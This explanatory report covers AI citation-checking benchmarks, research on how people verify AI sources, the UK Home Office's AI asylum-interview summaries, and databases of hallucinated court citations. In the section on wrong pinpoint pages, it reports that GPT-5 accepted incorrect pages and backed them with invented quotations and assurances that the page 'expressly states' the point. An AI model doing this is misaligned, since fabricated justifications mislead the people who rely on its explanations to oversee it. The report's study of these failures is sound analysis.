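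On the 390 texts set aside for testing, the GPT-5 agent flagged 82.8% of the planted errors (recall), but only 47.6% of its flags were real errors (precision), for an F1 score of 60.5%. Without search, GPT-5 found only 63.1% of the errors.

The table shows the recall of two agents for each fault. Qwen3.5-27B is a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Planted fault | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
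| Non-existent source | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Mismatched name and reference | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Misrepresentation | 84.0% | 49.6% |

Both models found nearly all the errors that a database lookup can expose. GPT-5 did much better than the other model at finding misquotations and misrepresentations, which requires reading the opinion, and it spent nearly half of its actions searching within opinions. The difference on wrong pinpoint citations is small enough to be due to chance.

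GPT-5's 84.0% for misrepresentation probably overstates its ability. Of the benchmark's 416 misrepresentations, 258 are among the 300 statements written by language models (86% of them). A checker that flagged all 300 would score very well on that part of the test.

The agent also ran out of actions before finishing 36.7% of the test texts, although the median text had only two citations. It often repeated searches that had already failed. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking a whole document would need a much higher action limit or a more efficient agent.

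On the other hand, the agent found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief cited a case as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. Lawyers had presumably read that brief several times before filing it.

### Checking law behind a paywall

About a tenth of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected could not be found in CourtListener, a free database. Most of these used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. The researchers left them unaltered, so any flag on one of them counts as a false alarm. Of the 129 such citations in the test texts, Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% as false and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. The weaker models seem to have treated a case's absence from CourtListener as evidence that it did not exist, whereas GPT-5 often looked elsewhere or left the question open.

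American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but the page numbers that lawyers cite often come from commercial publishers' volumes, and free databases often lack them. An AI agent may therefore be able to read a whole opinion but not tell where a cited page begins. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) attributes GPT-5's low score on pinpoint citations to this lack of access rather than to the model's ability. People without a subscription have the same problem. Commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single query, which is expensive for a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer.

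Canada has a free national database, CanLII, whose coverage is generally complete for decisions after 2001. When a litigant cited cases that did not exist, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario pointed out that checking took only "a simple search on CanLII". Modern Canadian judgments also have numbered paragraphs, so a pinpoint citation does not depend on a publisher's page numbers. But when Liu and colleagues wrote, CanLII did not allow automated agents, so a developer could not use it to build a free checking tool.

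A council checking a summary of its own case file has better access to the sources, because it has the tribunal's transcript and the statute is free online. If access were the only problem, software should be good at catching errors in such a summary.

### Whether models can check a page they have in front of them

*Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026) removes the access problem by giving the model the text of the cited page. It tested fourteen model configurations. These included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than LePhantomCite's GPT-5, from August 2025. Stronger models have been released since.

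The researcher gave each model a paragraph of legal writing with one citation marked, along with the cited text, and asked whether that text supported the paragraph's claim. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. The models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time when the researcher replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. When the researcher changed only the page, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

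Missing page numbers may well explain most of GPT-5's 18.2% on LePhantomCite, but these results show that supplying the page doesn't solve the problem. The models tended to accept a page from the same case because it was about the same dispute. This is discouraging for anyone checking summaries of case files, where every page is about the same dispute.

In one example, a court had quoted the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that was not on the page. About two-thirds of GPT-5's explanations for accepting wrong pages included a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the point. An overseer who read the explanation instead of the page would be worse off than with no explanation.

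A plain text search would have caught some of these misses. When GPT-5 accepted the wrong page for a sentence containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. Stricter instructions also helped. When told to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely for being on topic, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 73.2% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59.8%, but it also rejected 19.5% of the correct citations, up from 13.1%.

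### False alarms when few citations are bad

A checker's precision depends on how many errors there are to find. In LePhantomCite, 1,107 of 4,499 citations are false, or 24.6%. An agency would hardly use a summarising tool with so many bad citations. To see what the GPT-5 agent would do with a better tool's output, one first has to work out how often it flags a correct citation:

> Errors found = 0.828 × 1,107 ≈ 917
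>
> All flags = 917 ÷ 0.476 ≈ 1,926
>
> False alarms = 1,926 − 917 = 1,009
>
> False-alarm rate = 1,009 ÷ (4,499 − 1,107) ≈ 29.7%

Now suppose that 2% of citations are bad. Out of 1,000 citations, 20 are bad and 980 are good. The agent finds about 17 of the bad ones and wrongly flags about 292 of the good ones, so its precision is 17 ÷ (17 + 292), or about 5%. The agent's error rates haven't changed, but there are far more good citations for it to flag wrongly.

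The calculation applies rates from the test texts to the whole benchmark. It treats each flag as one citation, although the agent can flag a quotation and a statement of law separately. It also assumes that real documents have the same mix of faults and that their correct citations are equally likely to raise false alarms. The recall figure is a little too high, since weighting the rates for each fault by the number of planted errors gives about 78%. The difference probably arises because two flags on the same error can both count as successes. None of these issues would raise the precision much.

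The table repeats the calculation with the court-opinion results from *Is this Citation on Point?*, as if all 20 bad citations had the wrong page.

| Checker | Bad citations found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, all five faults | 17 | 292 | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 12 | 128 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning and stricter instructions | 15 | 191 | 7% |
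| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 40 | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.6 raises the fewest false alarms because it seldom flags anything, and it misses nearly two-thirds of the errors. No checker in the table combines few false alarms with thorough detection.

Better access to law would reduce the false alarms only slightly. By the same calculation, GPT-5 raised roughly 300 false alarms on the test texts, and only 31 of these concerned citations missing from CourtListener.

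A precision of 5% can still be useful. An overseer who followed up every flag from the GPT-5 agent would read 309 sources instead of 1,000 and find 17 of the 20 errors. About three errors would remain among the 691 unflagged citations. This saves more than two-thirds of the work of checking every source. For an overseer who would otherwise check nothing, it adds 309 checks, with about 18 false alarms for every real error. Neither benchmark tested whether overseers would still take the flags seriously after a few weeks.

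### The trial with 127 law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial of law students that LLRX's roundup summarises. The 127 participants, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might receive, such as writing an email to a client or analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The researchers randomised which tool went with which assignment.

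According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), students did better work with AI on four of six assignments. Quality rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both tools also saved time on five assignments, 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Most of the gains in quality were in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. However, o1-preview did improve accuracy on the assignment closest to summarising a case file, in which students analysed a single document supplied to them.

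The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. In its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI, quotes the study's count of 4 for work without AI and advertises that the tool hallucinated even less than the students. With about 250 assignments in each group, 3 versus 4 is no evidence of a difference. Even 11 versus 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the two ways of working were equally prone to hallucinations, and each hallucination arose independently, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

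These are also counts of errors in finished work. A student who used o1-preview may have removed several invented cases before handing in the assignment, or there may have been none to remove. The totals reflect the combined work of students and tools, so they don't measure how well the students checked. Measuring that would require giving people a document with known errors, as Liu and colleagues did with software.

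University of Warwick's *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* describes an assessment in which second-year economics and management students had to evaluate the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Only 20% identified the hallucinations, even though the assessment counted towards their course. Stronger students did better. The answers were about economics, so lawyers checking answers about law may do better or worse.

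### Citations and trust

Citations should make answers easier to check, but they may also make people feel that checking is unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with a live question-answering system that gave participants a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the citations and asked how much they trusted each answer.

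Participants trusted an answer significantly more when it had citations, even random ones. Their trust was significantly lower when they had checked the citations. Checking may have lowered trust by exposing bad sources, but participants chose whether to check, so those who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found much the same in a larger randomised experiment with a sample representative of the American population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search. Links and citations increased their trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented. A tool that summarises case files could therefore gain a caseworker's trust by putting a section number after every sentence, whether or not the numbers were right.

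The largest of these experiments found weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a conversation in which a chatbot gave a correct or incorrect answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each group saw the answer with source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicators shown.

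The effect's disappearance is reassuring only where people find out that an answer was wrong. A caseworker who closes a file may never learn that its summary left out a payment. Participants also judged only a single example on a screen, and the study measured their ratings, not whether they checked anything.

### How often people open the sources

When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI in May 2025, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time but not always. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

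In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering, which brings up a preview, and 12% for clicking. Participants were still satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were less accurate.

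*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) reports a study of people using AI search engines that cited three sources per answer on average. When a question matched their own views, participants hovered over an average of 1.08 sources and clicked on 0.48. This matters when officials already have an opinion of a case, because a caseworker who suspects that a tenant is in arrears may be least likely to open the transcript when the summary matches that suspicion.

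The survey and the observations are consistent, because someone who opens one source in ten does verify some of the time. So when staff say they check summaries, an agency should not assume that they check most of the statements. Officials whose decisions others may review have more reason to check than people who use a chatbot out of curiosity, so the rates may be higher at work. But they would have to be much higher for source-checking to catch most errors.

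People seem to become more careful after encountering fabricated citations. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across them reported verifying more often. The students described their own behaviour, and careful students are also more likely to discover fabrications. If encountering errors does make people more careful, a more accurate tool may lead to less checking because its users encounter fewer errors.

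### Whether highlighting helps

Checking a source is quicker if the system takes the reader straight to the relevant words. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts from a source to a bare link, and to want each excerpt connected to the claim it supported. One said they might click on a source but would probably not do the extra work of checking it if they were in a rush.

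There are fewer experiments than this preference might suggest. Warren and colleagues review several, which tested different kinds of help:

- Kim and colleagues gave people sources alongside AI answers. People who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the answer, though some still relied on it too much.
- In a fact-checking task, people engaged more with evidence that opened within the page, for example from a dropdown button, than with links to other sites.
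- Do and colleagues coloured parts of an answer according to how factual they were. People found the answer easier to validate and trusted it more than plain text.
- Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance in another study, but people also rejected more correct answers.
- Programmers finished their tasks faster when software highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit.

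Highlighting in a summary can show the overseer which sentences are doubtful, while highlighting in the source can show where to check them. The studies of highlighting in this list concern doubtful or changeable parts of the AI's output, and only the work on programmers reports a gain in speed. According to Warren and colleagues, most research in this area has used general-knowledge questions or fact-checking, which differ considerably from checking a summary against an 80-page transcript. A caseworker would probably find the January payment faster if the system opened the transcript at the right page, but this is an inference from how people search, not a measured result.

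A highlight can also draw attention away from the text around it. If a system cites and highlights section 14(2) of the allotment statute, the overseer sees at once that the council must not re-let the plot, but may miss the unhighlighted exception for tenants in arrears on the next line. A reader who had to find subsection (2) unaided might have been more likely to read on. None of the experiments in the review tested for this. Showing the whole section could reduce the risk, but it would be unwise to assume that faster checking is equally thorough.

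### Where software and people fail

Software is best at catching errors that people could easily catch but often don't. A checking agent looks up every reference, while most people open few of them, and it can compare every quotation with the source text letter by letter. An agency therefore has little reason to rely on people to find invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations.

Misrepresentation is harder for both software and people to catch. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) considered misleading summaries and misread cases harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One had asked a legal research tool about temporary insanity in Missouri. It produced a reasonable-sounding account of how the courts had ruled and cited a case, but the lawyer read the case and found that the tool had misrepresented it.

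People have an advantage over software once they read the source. For *Is this Citation on Point?*, three legal analysts judged 23 of the test's citations from each dataset. They agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, and agreement stayed high when only the page number had changed, which is where the models did worst. The sample is too small for a precise comparison, and the analysts knew their task was to find faults. Still, the result suggests that people miss errors mostly because they don't check the source, while software misses them even after processing the source because it accepts a passage on the right subject.

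Neither an agent nor a person can catch an omission by following the summary's citations, because none of them lead to the January payment. Someone has to start from the transcript and look for what is missing from the summary.

Software can help with that. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats errors in summaries of witnesses' sworn pretrial testimony as inevitable, and aims to show the human checker omissions as well as unsupported claims. The difficulty is the same as with rare bad citations. A one-page summary of an 80-page transcript leaves out hundreds of facts, nearly all of them rightly. A tool that listed every omission would hide the January payment among remarks about hedges and water butts, so it also has to judge which facts could change the decision. For the tenant, that depends on a six-month statutory limit that the transcript may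 never quote.

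## A deployed system: AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides asylum claims from what claimants say in interviews and from information about the countries they have fled. It uses separate AI tools to summarise these two kinds of material. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in those countries.

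Most of what outsiders know about the tools in use comes from Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. According to its *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Methods Analytics developed the tools with the ministry. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to the group's later publication, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026).

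### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two of its decision-making units and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 each time | 30 |
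| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes of reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes of looking for country information |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| References to the source | No | Yes |

The 23 minutes saved were a 32% reduction, so caseworkers without summaries must have spent about 72 minutes on a transcript and those with summaries about 49. These times are rough because caseworkers logged them themselves, and the units may not be typical because the Home Office chose them based on availability.

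Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Even after this screening, six of the 26 users who responded to a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the information. Twenty said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information.

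The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups. Similar proportions passed, and no reviewer blamed a faulty decision on the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. This finding applies only to summaries that a specialist has already read, because caseworkers in the pilot never saw the worst 9%.

### Summaries without references

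The pilot summaries did not indicate where in the transcript their information came from. The designers left references out to keep the tool technically simple, and the Home Office noted that it could revisit the choice. Some caseworkers said that they saved hardly any time because the references were missing.

Suppose a summary states that the police detained the claimant twice. To check this, a caseworker has to find both occasions in 50 pages of questions and answers. Searching for "detained" may not help, since the claimant may have said "they took me to the station" on page 12 and "I was there for three nights" on page 31. With page references, the check would take a minute or two.

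The policy search tool does give references, and the Home Office designed it so that caseworkers must open the full country note before relying on the information. Users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers represented the notes accurately, and 5% (two people) were not.

The comparison does not show that references caused the larger time saving. Searching a library of policy notes is a different task from reading one transcript, and a search assistant might save more time even without references. Different caseworkers in different units tried the two tools. The response rate was 78% for policy search and 43% for the summaries, and specialists had removed bad summaries beforehand but had not screened the search tool's answers in the same way. To measure the effect of references, the Home Office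 would have to give comparable caseworkers the same summaries with and without them.

### From the pilot to every caseworker

All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search tool since July 2025, and the summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026. Three days before that launch, an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In the written answer *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, described no check on summaries before use. Norris wrote that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks on decisions cover whether they considered every document submitted. There was specialist testing and a dedicated inbox for errors in the policy search tool, but the same arrangements for interview summaries were still "being set out" on the day the summarisation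 tool went live.

In the pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers used it. They now check only a sample afterwards, so a caseworker may decide a claim using a bad summary that nobody else has read.

Specialist testing of the policy search tool has since ended. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed this in August 2026.

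The Home Office has released little that would let outsiders assess the checks. It has withheld the prompt, the standing instructions that largely determine what the model includes and omits. It also refused a request for information about how it evaluated the pilots. The Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, upheld that refusal on 8 June 2026, accepting that the material concerned policy formulation and that some of it was confidential (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The public therefore doesn't know what standard specialists applied when they rejected 9% of the pilot summaries.

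Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that other public bodies, including the schools inspectorate and the courts and prosecution services, have listed their summarising tools there. The Home Office replied that it had begun developing the tools before registration became mandatory and was completing its records retrospectively.

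### The 203 checks

The only published figures on the quality of the live summaries come from the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request about quality assurance after deployment. Illingworth links to and discusses the reply. Specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed.

That leaves 19 summaries, which neither Illingworth nor EIN explains. They may be summaries that a specialist flagged for a reason other than failure. Both failed and flagged summaries go to a second review, and the Home Office gave second-review results for 56, of which 30 failed. Only 45 summaries had failed the first time, so at least 11 of the 56 must have been flagged without failing. If the missing 19 were all flagged, 64 summaries would have qualified for a second review, and eight of them would have been waiting for one when the Home Office replied. This explanation is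 consistent with the figures, but it is a guess.

Open Rights Group reports failure rates of 22% (45 of 203 summaries) at the first stage and 15% (30 of 203) at the second. Adding the two rates would presumably count many of the same summaries twice. Which rate is the better estimate depends on whether the second review corrects the first or just repeats it with another reader. If all 19 unexplained summaries were unfit for use, the first-stage rate would be 32% (64 of 203).

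Open Rights Group also calculates that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, but the total number of summaries is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many the tool produced. The estimate is based on the average of 17,515 asylum cases the Home Office handles each month, or about 70,000 from April to July. That total may count cases more than once if they stay open for several months, and not every open case has a new interview. The tool was also live for only the last few days of April. Counting three months instead of four gives about 52,500 cases and a checked share of 0.4%. The share would be higher still if the tool produced far fewer summaries than that.

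### A confidence interval for the failure rate

A sample of 203 can be large enough to estimate a failure rate even if it is a tiny fraction of the total. What matters is mostly the number checked and how the Home Office chose them. The usual approximate calculation is:

> Share that failed = 45 ÷ 203 ≈ 0.222
>
> Standard error = √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203) ≈ 0.029
>
> 95% confidence interval ≈ 0.222 ± 1.96 × 0.029 ≈ 0.165 to 0.279

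The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary between random samples. If the Home Office drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of them would contain the true failure rate. The interval from this sample is 16.5% to 27.9%. Wilson's formula, which is somewhat more accurate for proportions, gives 17.0% to 28.4%.

The interval is valid only if the specialists picked the 203 at random from all the summaries produced in the period. Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", which doesn't specify how the summaries were chosen. If specialists concentrated on summaries that caseworkers had complained about, the true rate could be much lower than 22%. If they took most of them from one unit with short, simple interviews, it could be higher. The interval also requires that the checks were independent and that all the specialists applied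 the same standard. The second reviews cast some doubt on whether the standard was the same, since 26 of the 56 summaries did not fail the second time.

The interval also does not account for the 19 unexplained summaries. Counting them all as failures gives a rate of 32%, above the top of either interval. For these figures, the gap in the Home Office's answer therefore matters more than the sample size.

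Open Rights Group compares the 22% with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the live tool does significantly worse. The interval lies well above 9%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference if the sample was random. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information, while the live checks use a different pass mark. The tool may have got worse, its cases may be harder than those in the two pilot units, or the new test may be stricter in some respects. Given these figures, the Home Office has no basis for assuming that the pilot's 9% still holds.

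### A pass mark that tolerates omissions

Specialists score each summary on five criteria. According to the Home Office's reply, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if a specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A summary doesn't fail for a low score on relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts.

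A hypothetical claimant tells the interviewer about a quarrel with neighbours over land on page 4 of the transcript, and about a beating by the police after a protest on page 38. The summary describes the land dispute accurately but does not mention the protest. Persecution for political opinion is a ground for refugee status, while a quarrel over land usually isn't, so the omission could decide the case. The summary might still get full marks for consistency, because everything in it agrees with the transcript.

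A sensible specialist who had spotted the protest would probably still fail the summary on usefulness, because it points the caseworker to the wrong reason for the claim. But the rule doesn't require this. "Useful for orientation" is a lenient standard, and a summary can give a general idea of a case while leaving out a fact that would win it. The 22% therefore counts only summaries that failed this test, and the share with a serious omission could be higher. The Home Office could answer the question by publishing the relevance scores it already has for the 203.

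Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, and Illingworth found that it had received seven reports in four months. Specialists found 45 failures in a sample of 203, so unless the sample was very unrepresentative, caseworkers must have seen far more than seven bad summaries. They either missed the faults or didn't report them. Someone who reads a summary and then skims the transcript would be unlikely to notice that the protest was missing.

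### Whether the time saved is time not spent reading

The Home Office maintains that none of this endangers decisions, because people make them from the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a statement that a spokesperson gave to WIRED in October 2026. The spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools only help them in "navigating interview records and policy information", and that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation. The department also regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout, according to the spokesperson.

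On this account, an omission does little harm because the caseworker will read page 38 anyway. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes the Home Office says the summaries save is time spent reviewing the transcript, so caseworkers save it only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

The summary could save time even if caseworkers still read the transcript. A caseworker may read it more than once, perhaps soon after the interview and again when writing the decision weeks later, and the summary could replace the second reading. The Home Office describes the tool's purpose as speeding up "(re)familiarisation", and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Knowing the outline also makes a long transcript quicker to follow.

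The pilot's figures are compatible with either view. Assuming 250 words a page and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 50-page transcript takes 50 minutes to read once. Caseworkers with summaries spent about 49 minutes on average, which is just about enough to read such a transcript in full. Those without summaries spent 72 minutes, which left time to reread parts of it. Both groups had time to spare if the typical transcript was shorter than 50 pages, but some caseworkers with summaries were probably skimming if it was longer. The Home Office did not publish the average length, and an average would not show whether some caseworkers read only the summary.

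Illingworth's objection therefore puts the burden on the Home Office to show that caseworkers don't skip evidence, though it doesn't prove that they do. The Home Office has offered two kinds of evidence. First, no caseworker interviewed in the pilot thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of what influences them. Second, reviewers check whether a caseworker considered all the documents. They can tell from a decision whether the caseworker discussed the interview, but they can hardly tell whether the caseworker read every page.

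A caseworker who follows the rule exactly may still miss a faulty summary. Sara Alsherif and Sanjana Deen point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing from Open Rights Group, that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the tool's output against the source. Comparing the summary with the transcript is a separate task from reading the transcript, and it takes extra time. Page references would shorten the comparison more than the reading.

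Caseworkers under pressure are less likely to read thoroughly. According to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that asylum decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the Home Office cleared its backlog. Tired caseworkers overlook things without AI too, and a good summary might remind them of a passage they had forgotten, but they are also the people most likely to read only the summary.

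The time saved by the AI summaries has not led to more decisions overall. Open Rights Group's analysis of Home Office data, which EIN reports, found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't show that the tool is to blame, since staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect them. But ministers can't yet point to national results that confirm the pilot's time saving either.

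### What claimants are told, and the legal opinion of March 2026

Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used AI in considering their claims. It did not tell them during the pilot either. Illingworth notes that claimants are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary of it. The claimant, who is most likely to notice that the protest is missing, therefore has no chance to point it out.

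In March 2026, before the summaries went live nationally, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint legal opinion it had commissioned. The lawyers conclude that procedural fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and how, and to receive the summaries the AI generates. They think the failure to tell claimants is likely to be unlawful.

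The lawyers also make a separate argument from data protection law. A summary of an interview is personal data about the claimant, who has a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The lawyers find a breach if the tool produces inaccurate summaries, if the Home Office does not tell claimants that it will use the tool, or if it denies them access to the output. Claimants need both that notice and that access to have errors corrected.

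Several other arguments depend on whether the caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript. If so, and the summary leaves out something relevant, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker failed to consider relevant evidence. If the summary is wrong, the decision may rest on a material error of fact. The High Court of Australia reasoned in much the same way about the mining company's omitted submissions. The Home Office's rule that caseworkers must read everything is a good answer to these arguments in any case where the caseworker followed it.

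It is a weaker reply to the argument from fairness. The Home Office might argue that a summary is only a working aid, like a caseworker's notes, which nobody sends to claimants. The comparison is imperfect because a caseworker has already read the transcript when taking notes, while an AI summary can shape what its reader expects to find there. Still, a court could accept the argument, particularly if the Home Office showed that caseworkers decide from the transcript.

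The opinion also cites the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s case, which requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. The lawyers argue that the Home Office has a heightened duty to find out how accurate its tools are and how they affect decisions, because so much is at stake in an asylum claim. The 203 checks are some evidence that it is trying. A court might ask why a failure rate of about a fifth led to no published change, and why a summary cannot fail on relevance. Claimants often fear torture or inhuman treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits. The lawyers doubt that the Home Office would assess such claims rigorously enough if its tools created a risk of overlooked facts without adequate safeguards.

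A campaigning organisation commissioned the opinion, which is not a court judgment. The lawyers worked from public information and mostly wrote of risks and likelihoods. They thought no clear guidance required caseworkers to consider all the original material, but Norris stated in Parliament the following month that they must.

### References, inspection and litigation since the rollout

It is still unclear whether the live tool gives references to the transcript. The legal opinion lists the ability to cross-reference a summary to its source as a missing safeguard, but it predates the national rollout. Illingworth makes the same criticism six months after the rollout, but supports it with the evaluation of the pilot. The Home Office's evaluation recommended dealing with the tool's limitations before any full rollout, so the designers may have added references by April 2026. Norris's answer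 that month mentions only "a concise summary document". A single specimen summary, with the personal details removed, would show whether the tool gives references.

No inspection had focused on the tools by October 2026, though the chief inspector had looked at least briefly at one of them. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate told WIRED that it was aware of concerns and referred to its finding the previous year that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". That was probably the policy search tool, since the summaries were not yet in general use. The finding may come from ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, for which the inspectorate examined casework between June and December 2025. The inspectorate has also asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses next year's topics, but will not confirm which it is considering until it publishes its priorities.

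Open Rights Group mentioned no court challenge to either tool in its October findings, and a claimant would have to discover that a summary existed before bringing one. In a case reported in July 2026, a senior judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, suggested that the Home Office might have used AI-generated or "hallucinated" information in refusing a Moroccan woman and her child. The refusal cited a supposedly authoritative country policy note from July 2021. The judge's suggestion does not establish that either tool was responsible, and it concerned information about a country, not an interview. An error of that kind is easier to expose than the omission of a claimant's protest from an undisclosed summary, because anyone can ask to see the cited note.

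## False citations in court filings, and the duties courts impose

Judges seldom see errors in government summaries, because hardly anyone outside the agency sees them. They see false citations in court filings much more often, because an opponent reads each filing and a judge has to rule on it. Researchers have collected well over two thousand decisions involving such citations. Most concern legal arguments rather than summaries, but they show how people come to rely on faulty AI output in their work and who finds the errors.

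### Two collections of cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were a problem for courts. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easiest to get.

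Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions.

Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom. It grew from 76 entries on 3 September 2026, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, to 100 on 28 October, when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. His criteria are looser than Charlotin's. The 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors as well as related false citations, and two may concern the same judgment, so the tracker does not show that British courts have found 100 cases of AI hallucination.

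The table shows how Charlotin's database has grown. The earlier totals come from Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), a copy of the database from May 2026, and Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
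| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far.

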